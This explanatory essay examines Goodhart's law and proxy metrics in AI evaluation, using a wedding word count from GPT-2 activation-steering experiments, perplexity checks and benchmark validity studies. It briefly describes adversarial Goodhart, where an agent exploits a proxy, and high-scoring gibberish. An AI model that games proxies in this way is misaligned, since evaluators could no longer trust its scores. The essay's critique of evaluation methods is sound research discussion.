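# Goodhart's law and proxy metrics in evaluating AI behaviour, with the word-count metric as a case

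## What a proxy is, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it stands for once people or systems optimise the measure. It began as an economist's remark about the money supply, and social scientists and AI researchers later adopted it. It matters for evaluating AI systems because evaluators often cannot measure the property they care about, so they count something else and treat the count as if it were that property.

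Suppose a researcher alters a language model to talk about weddings whatever the prompt, and wants to know whether it worked. Reading thousands of the model's texts would take too long, so she writes a short script that counts words such as "wedding", "bride" and "marry" in each text and averages the counts. If the average rises from almost zero to two or three per text, she concludes that the model now talks about weddings. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

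The *target property* is what the evaluator wants to detect or bring about in the texts, which in this case is being about weddings. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity she uses in its place. Her proxy is the *word-count metric*, which is the number of words from a fixed topic list that appear in a model's output, usually averaged over many outputs.

A proxy can mislead before anyone optimises it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in electronic medical records that best predict a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, among them accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The records contained billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and whether a patient has a code depends on whether they can afford a doctor, go to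 one and receive the right tests. The model had largely found people who use a lot of health care. Nobody was trying to change the number of stroke codes. The codes had recorded something other than strokes from the start, which is a failure of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it.

Goodhart's law describes a different problem, where a proxy that tracks its target property well enough in ordinary use may stop doing so under *optimisation pressure*. Optimisation pressure is how strongly people or systems select or train outputs, models or methods to score high on the proxy.

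### The language-model terms

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, and can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates the probabilities again. The text it writes after a prompt is a *completion*. Because the draw is usually random, one prompt yields many different completions, and a single completion with four wedding words in it is weak evidence, which is why the metric averages the count over many completions.

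While the model runs, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A *steering vector* is another list of numbers, which a researcher adds to the activations to shift what the model writes. She first multiplies it by a factor called the *steering strength*, or coefficient. At strength zero, the model behaves as it did before. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so she can switch it on and off.

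*Perplexity* measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave the i-th token probability p_i in view of the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i ).

If a model gave every token in the text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20, the same as for a uniform choice among twenty tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means that the text was more predictable to the model. Researchers who alter a model often use perplexity as a proxy for whether the text still reads like normal English, but a text that repeats one phrase over and over can also have a very low perplexity.

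### Describing, choosing and training

How much pressure a proxy comes under depends on how people use the score. The pressure is lowest when they use it only to describe, as when a researcher counts the wedding words in a thousand completions and reports the average, and nothing the model writes depends on the number. In the terms of *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the count is then a measure, a rule that assigns a number to each state of a system, and it becomes a metric when somebody uses it to make decisions. Gresham College's *The perverse and the reverse* similarly distinguishes measures, which are in theory isolated facts, from targets, which carry pay or some other incentive.

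She may also use the score to choose which of ten completions to keep, which of twenty steering strengths to adopt, or which of several steering methods to recommend. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of this, the chooser accepts only states whose proxy score M is at least a threshold c. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat optimisation in general as steadily raising such a threshold. For example, the researcher might discard every completion with fewer than two wedding words, then fewer than five, then fewer than fifteen. Each step favours completions with any feature that raises the score, and being about a wedding is only one such feature. But she can choose only from completions the model already produces, and if one in a million is just the word "wedding" repeated forty times, she will probably never see it.

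Training removes that limit. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards a better score, scores the adjusted model's new outputs, and repeats. After enough rounds, a way of scoring well that was extremely rare at first can become the model's usual behaviour. This is the ordinary way to build AI systems. Thomas and Uminsky quote a textbook that describes training as a search for parameters that significantly reduce a cost function, a numerical score of the model's errors, and they conclude that "deep learning is a process in which a measure is the target".

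The order is a rule of thumb, since choosing the best of ten million completions puts more pressure on a word count than three small steps of training would. A researcher can also move from describing to choosing without noticing. If she reports a count, adjusts the steering strength and counts again, she has started to choose, even if she still thinks of the count as a description. A reader who sees only the final setting cannot tell how many others she tried.

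### From the money supply to exam results

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to add up the money in an economy, and each country tended to pick the total whose relation to national income, and hence to inflation, had looked most stable. The British economist Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in an encyclopedia entry, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that many of these relations had broken down by 1975. Some deterioration was no surprise after an oil shock and a property boom and bust, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the totals that the banks had chosen as targets.

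At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The bank published his paper in 1976, and the remark is now easiest to find in the reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Goodhart says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and that it rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

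*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) uses wedding rings as an example. Couples buy rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales predict births a year or so later. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples marry without them or have children without marrying, and ring sales no longer predict births. Steele's point is that the correlation was real but depended on the arrangements in force during data collection. He also quotes a milder statement by Goodhart, that past relationships depended on the policy of their time and that there would be "no guarantee of their exact continuation in the future" under another policy. Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated the collapse for effect.

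Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who worked on the evaluation of public programmes, formulated a related law in the same decade, and Manheim and Garrabrant think that he arguably has precedence. Campbell's law says that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart had described only the breakdown of a relation, whereas Campbell also described damage to the process being monitored. For example, a scheme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how far pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be good indicators where teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when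 the scores become the aim of the teaching. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's account of audit in British universities. Her example was the 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it helps to tell students apart. She noted that Keith Hoskin had described this as Goodhart's law in a 1996 essay on accountability. Later writers differ on who deserves credit. Goodhart's entry and McIntyre (2000) both credit Strathern with the restatement, though McIntyre adds that she followed Hoskin. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with popularising it.

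Strathern's popular sentence is broader and blunter than Goodhart's. Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities, which economists had observed while nobody was trying to control either of them. He qualified his claim with "tend to", and his condition is pressure, which comes in degrees. Strathern mentions only one quantity, omits "tend to", and makes becoming a target sound all-or-nothing. For a word count, Goodhart's wording is more useful because it prompts an evaluator to ask in which texts anyone observed the link between count and topic, and how much pressure anyone has put on the count since.

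Both wordings leave open what happens to the target property. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish the possibilities by raising the threshold on the proxy and tracking both the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining cases and the average value of the goal in those cases. If the correlation stays positive and the goal reaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. If the correlation falls to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum, they call the effect benign. The effect is weak if the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. In the benign case, every completion that passes the threshold would be thoroughly about weddings, but the count would no longer show which was most about weddings. It would have ceased to be a good measure in Strathern's sense, even though the researcher would have the completions she wanted.

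Economists often mention the law together with the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to using relations found in old data to forecast the effects of new policies. People act on their expectations about policy, so a new policy changes their behaviour, and the old relations change with it. For example, if firms raise output only when prices rise faster than they had expected, data from a period of steady policy will show inflation and output rising together. A government that relied on this relation and raised inflation permanently would not get permanently higher output, because firms would come to expect the higher inflation.

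Goodhart holds that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general. It also covers authorities, who want to show that they met their own targets and so may change their conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the figures. He grants that the Lucas critique rests on a deeper analysis than his own remark did. Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic, because economists can address the Lucas critique by building people's likely reactions into their models. The Lucas critique also depends on people anticipating a policy. In AI evaluation, the link between wedding words and weddings can break without any such anticipation, when a researcher increases the strength of a steering vector.

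### Four mechanisms

"Goodhart's law" has thus come to cover failures with quite different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant sort them by mechanism, building on an earlier forum post in which Garrabrant had counted "(at least) four". They speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish these variants:

- In regressional Goodhart, whoever selects high scores also selects lucky errors, so the target property is lower than the score suggests.
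- In extremal Goodhart, the scores reach extremes at which the relation between proxy and target property differs from the one that held in ordinary cases.
- In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the target property.
- In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy.

Selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart, even when nobody intervenes in the system. Causal Goodhart requires the person using the proxy to act on the system in a way that changes how its parts relate. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party, who may use any of the other mechanisms, for instance by pushing scores to an extreme or manipulating the metric directly. An evaluator who classifies a failure as adversarial therefore knows that a second party caused it, but still has to find out how.

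Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the forms often occur together. They also warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, but his monetary case shows how the mechanisms can mix. A bank that picks the monetary total with the most stable record will tend to pick one whose record was partly luck, and the later breakdown may have happened partly because that luck did not last. Financial institutions could also easily devise new types of assets, which is the explanation McIntyre quotes from a 1990 reference book. The mechanisms can mix in the wedding count too. A researcher who tries twenty steering strengths and keeps the one with the highest count may have picked a lucky batch of completions, moved into a range where the old link between count and topic no longer holds, and used a vector that makes the listed words more probable without making the text any more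 about weddings. Counting again on fresh completions would reveal the luck but would not correct the other two faults.

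## The word-count metric in the steering experiments on GPT-2

The wedding count comes from work that a group of AI safety researchers led by Alex Turner put online in May 2023 and later expanded into a paper. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tried to change the topic or mood of a language model's writing without training the model, using weddings as their running example. They used GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. The model dates from 2019 and often wrote incoherent text even without steering, so the results are outdated as evidence of what language models can do. They are still useful for studying the metric, because the team published its word list, its settings and several other measurements of the same steering vector.

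### Making and adding the vector

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, and its activations before each layer are 1,600 numbers per token. The team made and used the wedding vector in five steps:

1. Run the model on the single word "weddings" and record the numbers just before a chosen layer, for example layer 6.
2. Run the model on a blank space and record the numbers at the same place.
3. Subtract the numbers for the blank from the numbers for "weddings". The difference is the steering vector.
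4. Multiply the vector by the steering strength.
5. Start the model on the real prompt, pause it before layer 6, add the multiplied vector to the numbers for the first word of the prompt, and let the remaining layers run.

If h stands for the prompt's numbers, h₊ for those of "weddings", h₋ for those of the blank and c for the steering strength, the altered numbers are

h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋).

Suppose for simplicity that the model held one number per token: 36 for "weddings", 6 for the blank and 20 for the first word of the prompt. Steering at strength 1 would raise the 20 to 50, and at strength 2 to 80.

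GPT-2 treats "weddings" as one token, so the vector changes the activations at only one position in the prompt. The effect spreads because later layers use earlier positions to predict the next token.

The team also built vectors from whole sentences. They subtracted "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly", added the result before layer 20 at strength 4, and prompted the model with "I went up to my friend and said". One completion began, "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season."

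Turner and colleagues searched for this result without training anything. They tried different pairs of phrases, usually with strengths between 3 and 20 and layers between 6 and 24, and they admit that they have no complete statistics on the search. For each demonstration, they showed the most striking of the first three results. The results were therefore selected, but by reading the texts rather than by counting words.

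### Nine words

For larger comparisons the team needed a number, so they counted nine words: *wedding*, *weddings*, *wed*, *marry*, *married*, *marriage*, *bride*, *groom* and *honeymoon*. The list leaves out many wedding words, such as "ceremony" and "bridesmaid".

The team had first asked text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to rate how far each completion was about weddings. Overall, the ratings looked like a relatively unbiased estimate, but they often seemed bad, and the team couldn't see how the model arrived at them. They decided to just count the words instead.

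The grader's flaws matter less than that description suggests. The team wanted averages, and if the ratings were roughly unbiased, the ones that were too high and too low would largely cancel over a hundred completions. With the word count, anyone can check the score of a single text, and the script gives the same answer every time, but if the list misses some kinds of wedding text, averaging over more completions won't correct that.

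The choice is still defensible because the team mostly used the count to compare one setting of a vector with another, and an error of the same size in both settings cancels out. This works only if the error is the same in both, and one of their tests gives some reason to doubt that it is.

### Where in the prompt to add the vector

The vector covers fewer tokens than the prompt, so a researcher has to choose where in the prompt to add it. The team compared the front, middle and end of "I went up to my friend and said". For each position, they generated 100 completions using the vector for "wedding" minus a blank, added before layer 6 at strength 1.

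| Position | Average number of listed words | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.70 | Coherent |
| Middle | 0.81 | Coherent |
| End | 0.87 | Incoherent |

When the vector was added at the position with the highest count, many completions had faulty grammar where the prompt ended and the model's own writing began. This is probably because GPT-2 chooses its first new token from the numbers at the last position of the prompt, so the model has little chance to combine a vector added there with the rest of the sentence.

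The team looked at the most probable next tokens after "said" and found "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer" among the top five. A reader pointed out that these follow well from "wedding", though not from the prompt. None of the four is on the list, so they can't have raised the score of the end position directly.

Is the ranking real, though? Each average comes from only 100 completions. A simple way to estimate the chance error is to assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard error of the difference between front and end is

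√(0.70/100 + 0.87/100) ≈ 0.125.

The observed difference is 0.17, or about 1.4 standard errors. If position made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in roughly one comparison in six. The team would have needed more than 400 completions per position to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.17 at the usual 5% level.

The answer depends on how the words were spread over the completions, which can't be determined from the averages alone. If no completion contained more than one listed word, the standard error would be only 0.057, and the gap would be three times that. If a few completions contained most of the words, the standard error would be larger than 0.125 and the gap would mean even less. The team said they would like to repeat the test with more prompts and completions. Turner and colleagues nonetheless report as a finding that later positions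 steer more strongly and that the last one reliably breaks the syntax.

This test is a poor example of Goodhart's law. Anyone who chose the position by the word count alone would have chosen the broken text, but choosing among three positions puts very little optimization pressure on a proxy. The team also read the completions instead of choosing by the count alone, and in the paper they add the vector at the front. The test doesn't show that the count stopped tracking the topic either, because a badly formed sentence can still be about a wedding.

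The word-count metric did not measure readability, which the researchers also cared about. This gap in validity existed at all three positions. Evidence of a Goodhart effect would have to show the link between count and topic weakening as selection on the count became stronger. The point about readability holds even if the ranking is noise, because incoherent completions lost no points for being incoherent.

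### Part of the vector, and too much of it

The team relied more heavily on the word count when they asked how GPT-2 stores the idea of a wedding. They took the vector for "wedding" minus a blank and added only the first tenth of its 1,600 numbers, then the first two tenths, and so on up to the whole vector. They added it before layer 6 at strength 4, using six prompts and generating 100 completions for each combination of prompt and fraction. The team's leader had given 75% odds that a partial vector wouldn't work, because he expected that removing half of the numbers would leave a vector pointing in quite a different direction.

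For five of the prompts, wedding words did not appear until the team had added at least 60% of the vector, and the count then generally rose. For "I went up to my friend and said", the count peaked at 70%, or 1,120 numbers, and was lower with the whole vector. Turner and colleagues describe the completions at the peak as more about weddings than those from the whole vector. They take the peak as evidence that GPT-2's wedding feature is in particular places among the 1,600 numbers rather than spread evenly over them.

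This inference holds only if the drop in the count means that the completions are less about weddings. A reader of the first write-up suggested that the full vector might overshoot at strength 4, or that the fixed word list might be at fault. The reader proposed a less rigid measure that would compare each completion with a reference text about weddings. The peak could also be due to chance, since it is the highest of eleven averages for one prompt out of six.

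The team read a completion from the peak, in which a man tells his friend that he is going to get married and the friend doesn't believe him. It was coherent and on topic. But explaining what happened between 70% and 100% would require comparing it with completions from the full vector.

Steering can also be far too strong. The team raised the strength from 4 to 100 while steering before layer 20 with the sentence about constantly talking about weddings. The model's reply began with broken phrases and continued, "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore." The garbled sample contains "wedding" twice, so it scores 2, more than double the average at any of the three positions in the placement test. This single sample shows only that garbled text can score well. Later steering studies examine the effects of increasing the strength.

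The team also made a vector from "Anger" minus "Calm", which still gave readable text at strength 2,000. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so once the vector outweighs everything else at a position, multiplying it further changes little. This makes the result at 2,000 less surprising, but the team could not explain why 100 was too much for the wedding vector. An evaluator therefore can't set one safe limit on strength for all vectors, and the word count doesn't show when a vector has passed its limit.

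### The layer sweep: an average or a share

The largest test using the word count compared the model's 48 layers. For each layer, Turner and colleagues generated 200 completions of 40 tokens from the same prompt about the friend, using the vector for "weddings" minus a blank at strength 1. The vector increased the use of wedding words even at the first layer, and its effect peaked at layer 6 and then steadily weakened. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained at least one listed word, against about 2% without steering. With 200 completions, the standard error on a share of 90% is about two percentage points, so the vector clearly made GPT-2 use these words more often.

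The sampling settings affect the size of the result. At each step the model sampled only from its most probable tokens, taking just enough to cover 30% of the probability. If a single token had more than 30%, the model always chose it. So if a vector makes "wedding" the most likely next word at some point, a moderate change in probability can produce a very large change in the share.

The settings also included a frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely the more often it has already appeared. This probably lowered the counts. Turner and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when words from the steering vector appear too often. A researcher could therefore change the score noticeably without changing the vector.

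There is also some confusion over which statistic the sweep reports. Turner and colleagues write of an average count in their results, but the accompanying chart shows the share of completions with at least one listed word. The two can disagree, as in this invented example of two settings with ten completions each:

| Setting | Listed words in each completion | Average | Share with at least one |
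|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 30% |

Setting B has the higher average count, but setting A has the larger share of texts that mention weddings. If the researcher wants a model that brings up weddings whenever it writes, A is better. A few texts that repeat wedding words many times can raise the average, while a text with one passing mention adds as much to the share as a text entirely about a wedding. Reporting only that "the wedding count went up" doesn't tell the reader whether more texts mentioned weddings or a few texts repeated the words.

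In the actual sweep, the average count and the share of completions containing a listed word both peaked at layer 6. The average there was nearly 1.8 words per completion, and the share was above 90%. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with that average, the share would have been about 83%, so the words were spread more evenly than the Poisson assumption implies. If the same was true in the placement test, its standard error was somewhat smaller than 0.125, and the ranking of the three positions is a little less likely to be noise.

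The average of 1.8 is oddly high compared with the 0.70 the team found when they added the vector at the front. Both tests used the same model, prompt, layer, position and strength, and the gap is more than eight standard errors under the Poisson assumption, so chance can't explain it. The steering word was singular in the placement test and plural in the sweep. The completions may also have differed in length, and a longer text has more room for listed words. Whatever the cause, an average word count means little outside the exact set-up that produced it.

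### Perplexity, token probabilities and human ratings

Besides counting words, the team measured GPT-2's perplexity, with and without the vector, on each sentence of two essays written by GPT-4, one about the wedding industry and one about shipping. A good wedding vector should make the wedding sentences easier for the model to predict, which means lower perplexity, and leave the shipping sentences unaffected. Adding the vector before layer 16 at strength 1 multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on the wedding sentences and by 0.994 on the shipping sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so it helped about as much on the wedding sentences but made the shipping sentences harder to predict.

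The perplexity check does not use the nine words, and different layers do best on it. Vectors added before layer 9 clearly raised the perplexity of the shipping sentences, which the team took as a sign that these vectors slightly damaged the model by making it spam wedding words. Between layers 10 and 17, the vector helped on wedding text without harming the rest. The word count was highest at layer 6, which is in the range where perplexity suggested damage. A researcher choosing by word count would therefore pick layer 6, while the paper's main example uses layer 16.

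This comes closer to Goodhart's law than the placement test does, because there are 48 layers to choose from, and the proxy and an independent measure give different best layers. It still isn't a clean case, because part of the rise in perplexity may be intended. The team's stated goal was to make the model talk about weddings whenever possible, and a model that does so should assign a lower probability to a sentence about shipping. Layer 6 also produced coherent completions in the placement test when the vector was added at the front. Whether layer 6 is a mistake depends on whether the researcher also wants the model to be able to write about other things.

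Turner and colleagues later repeated the perplexity check on 300,000 web documents. They sorted the documents by how often the nine listed words occurred and called a document wedding-related if it contained at least one. The perplexity ratio is exp(−X), where X is the average change in log-probability per token. (The paper gives −exp(X), which must be a slip because it would make every ratio negative.) The ratio fell from about 100% for documents with none of the listed words to about 96% for documents in which they made up 3% of the text. This confirms that the vector helps GPT-2 predict text in which these words are frequent. It supports the word count less strongly than the essays do, because Turner and colleagues used the same list to decide which documents were about weddings.

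The words on the team's list closely match the tokens that the vector made more likely. In a sample of 500 documents, the ten tokens whose probability rose most on average included "bride", "wedding", "weddings", "married" and "marry", five of the nine words that the team counted. The probability of "bride" rose about fivefold. "Dress" and "dating" also rose, as did the unexplained tokens "OG" and "08". For the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the team measured how far the vector moved the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The token "wedding" contributed more than thirty times as much to the divergence as any other token. The vector worked as intended, but a count of "wedding" is bound to rise when the vector acts so strongly on that word.

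To see whether steering damaged the model's general knowledge, Turner and colleagues gave it almost 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. The right answer appeared among the model's top guesses almost exactly as often with the wedding vector as without it. In a later version of the paper, they also used GPT-3.5 as a grader for other topics.

Finally, the team collected blinded ratings, in which people judged completions without knowing which ones came from the steered model. They reported that these ratings, ChatGPT's ratings, and the word counts all agreed with the perplexity results that steering worked in the cases they had examined. They gave no figures for the human ratings and, for simplicity, presented token probabilities instead. Human judges are the most direct check on whether a text is about weddings, so their agreement makes it unlikely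 that the vector only scattered wedding words through unrelated text. But because the team reported only a general agreement that steering works, we can't tell whether the judges would also have ranked the end position first, or preferred 70% of the vector to all of it.

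## Whether counting topic words measures the topic

A validity failure is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, because a high-scoring text that isn't about weddings looks the same whether the count was a poor measure from the start or became one under optimisation. If one in five texts with a listed word was off topic before anyone selected on the count, and one in five is off topic afterwards, the selection didn't make the measure worse, and the researcher should repair her word list. If the share rose from one in twenty to one in two, the selection broke a measure that used to work, and a longer list may only delay the next failure.

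To tell these cases apart, she needs to know the count's error rate on texts that nobody chose for their score. Turner and colleagues didn't publish one for their nine words.

### Kinds of validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of construct validity to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The term comes from psychological testing, where nobody can compare a personality score with the personality itself. Psychologists therefore check a test indirectly, and four of their checks suit the wedding count.

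*Content validity* is the degree to which a test represents all the important aspects of its subject. The nine words cover the couple, the act of marrying and the trip afterwards, but not the vows, guests, clothes or food. They also omit "bridal", "reception" and "ceremony". Steering made "ceremony" more likely, so the count misses part of the vector's effect.

A score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Steering GPT-2 worked by both the word count and perplexity, but the two measures gave different best layers. The perplexity test on web documents was a weaker check because it relied on the same nine words as the count.

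A score has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't track things it isn't meant to measure. The wedding count rises with the length of a text, repetition and any talk of marriage, including divorce law. A researcher could test the word list on some obituaries and divorce rulings. If these texts score as high as wedding stories, the list detects marriage in general.

*Predictive validity* is whether the score predicts what happens outside the test. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it didn't. The researchers steered Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it. Asked whether it would authorise a change to its tone and offered two answers, the model chose "Yes", but when asked without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without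 proper authorisation. Similarly, a model that uses many wedding words after "I went up to my friend and said" may not do so in a long conversation with a customer.

The count is fully repeatable, but none of these checks tests repeatability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, calls reliability necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of its subject.

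### Six short texts

The errors are easier to see in individual texts. The table shows the scores of six invented texts on the nine-word list, along with a reader's verdict on each. The scores count only whole words and ignore capitalization.

| | Text | Listed words | About a wedding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Her father walked her down the aisle. Her voice shook during the vows, and the guests threw rice on the church steps. | 0 | Yes |
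| B | He studied law in Leeds, married in 1931 and worked for the railways until he died. | 1 | No |
| C | It takes an hour to groom a poodle, or longer if the coat is matted. | 1 | No |
| D | I'd rather not discuss weddings or marriage. Could we talk about something else? | 2 | No |
| E | Wedding wedding the wedding is wedding and wedding. | 5 | No |
| F | The bride was late, so the groom sat down beside his mother and ate a mint. | 2 | Yes |

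Suppose the researcher flags every text with at least one listed word. She flags five texts, and the reader agrees that one of them, F, is about weddings. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that have the target property, here 1/5, or 20%. *Recall* is the share of texts with the target property that she flags. Text A is also about weddings, but she misses it, so recall is 1/2, or 50%. Texts B to E are false positives, and A is a false negative.

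The texts are deliberately hard cases, so 20% doesn't estimate the list's usual precision. The six texts average 1.8 listed words, about the same as the best layer in the GPT-2 sweep, but only two of them are about a wedding, so the average is weak evidence of how many texts are on topic.

If the researcher requires at least two listed words, she drops the biography and the poodle, and precision rises to 1/3. If she requires three, only the gibberish in E is left, and precision falls to 0.

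Editing the list also creates problems. Adding "aisle" and "vows" would catch A, but also stories about supermarkets and monks. Dropping "groom" and "married" would remove B and C but not F, which contains "bride", and a story that mentions only the groom would then score zero. The matching rule matters too, because a script that looks for the letters anywhere in the text would find "wed" in "Wednesday" and "followed".

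Readers could disagree about whether text D is about weddings. It mentions only weddings, but a researcher who wanted a model that chats about weddings would call it a failure. If the reader had judged D to be about weddings, precision would have been 40% and recall 67%. No word list can settle this question, so the researcher has to decide what "about weddings" means before she scores anything.

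Precision also depends on how common the topic is. Say the list catches 80% of wedding texts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If half of 1,000 texts from a steered model are about weddings, the list flags 400 correctly and 10 wrongly, for a precision of 98%. If only ten of 1,000 ordinary texts are about weddings, it flags 8 correctly and about 20 wrongly, so precision falls to 29% even though the list is the same and nobody has optimised anything.

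### When a count is good enough

Counting has several advantages. A script can score a hundred thousand completions at almost no cost. The whole method fits on one line, so a critic can point to the word that causes trouble. The count can be repeated years later with the same result, which isn't guaranteed with a grader that runs on a company's servers. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave slightly different replies to the same prompts at different times, even with random sampling switched off. A person can also audit a count in an afternoon by reading a hundred flagged texts and a hundred unflagged ones to estimate false positives and false negatives.

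How far those errors cancel in a comparison depends on the error rates in the two settings. Let π be the true share of texts about weddings, r the recall, and f the share of other texts that the list wrongly flags. The flagged share is then

s = π·r + (1 − π)·f.

If r and f are the same in two settings, the difference between the flagged shares is

s₁ − s₂ = (π₁ − π₂)·(r − f).

With a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the count measures a true difference of 50 percentage points as 34 points. It understates the effect but ranks the settings correctly, as long as it flags wedding texts more often than other texts.

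A word list can rank two settings in the wrong order if its recall differs between them. Suppose 60% of the texts in one setting are about weddings and the list catches 90% of them, while in another setting 80% are about weddings but the list catches only 60% of them because the writing is more varied. With no false positives, the list flags 54% of texts in the first setting and 48% in the second, so the setting with more wedding texts gets the lower score. This could well happen with steering vectors, because a vector that pushes hard on the word "wedding" produces wedding texts that the list catches more easily.

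A moderate change in recall matters more when the measured effect is small. It can't explain a rise from 2% to over 90% in the share of texts with a listed word, but it could produce or hide a gap of 0.17 words between two positions in a prompt.

Counting topic words also requires the topic to have its own vocabulary. Pres and colleagues accept the nine-word count as effective for steering towards a topic, but consider it less suitable for abstract behaviours, which lack such words. For example, true and false statements can use the same vocabulary. They add that a badly chosen list can make comparisons between behaviours unfair. A researcher with a good list for weddings and a poor one for politeness may mistake poor measurement of politeness for difficulty in steering towards it.

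### Benchmarks with the same weakness

Many benchmarks rest on proxies that nobody has checked this carefully. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition, which is also the difficulty with text D.

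Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a stored one, was the most common scoring method. At least 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for some of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Like the word count, it takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. These percentages are less reliable than their decimals suggest, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles had an average agreement of 0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

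Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unusable results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, which suggests that the two labels don't refer to separate abilities.

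BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks may only mean that the concepts being measured have several parts. They also didn't control for general ability, which could explain some of BBQ's correlation with reasoning.

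Desai and colleagues adapt a design that Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959. It measures several concepts with several methods each, then checks whether scores correlate by concept or by method. In Desai and colleagues' data, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Someone could run the same test on word lists by scoring texts for wedding and football content, both by counting words and by asking people. If the wedding count correlated more strongly with the football count than with people's ratings of the wedding content, it would mostly be measuring something that all counts share, such as text length.

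### Coding tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks look safer than word lists because a program runs the answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public Python projects, the model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. The target property is a correct fix, and the proxy is passing the tests. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

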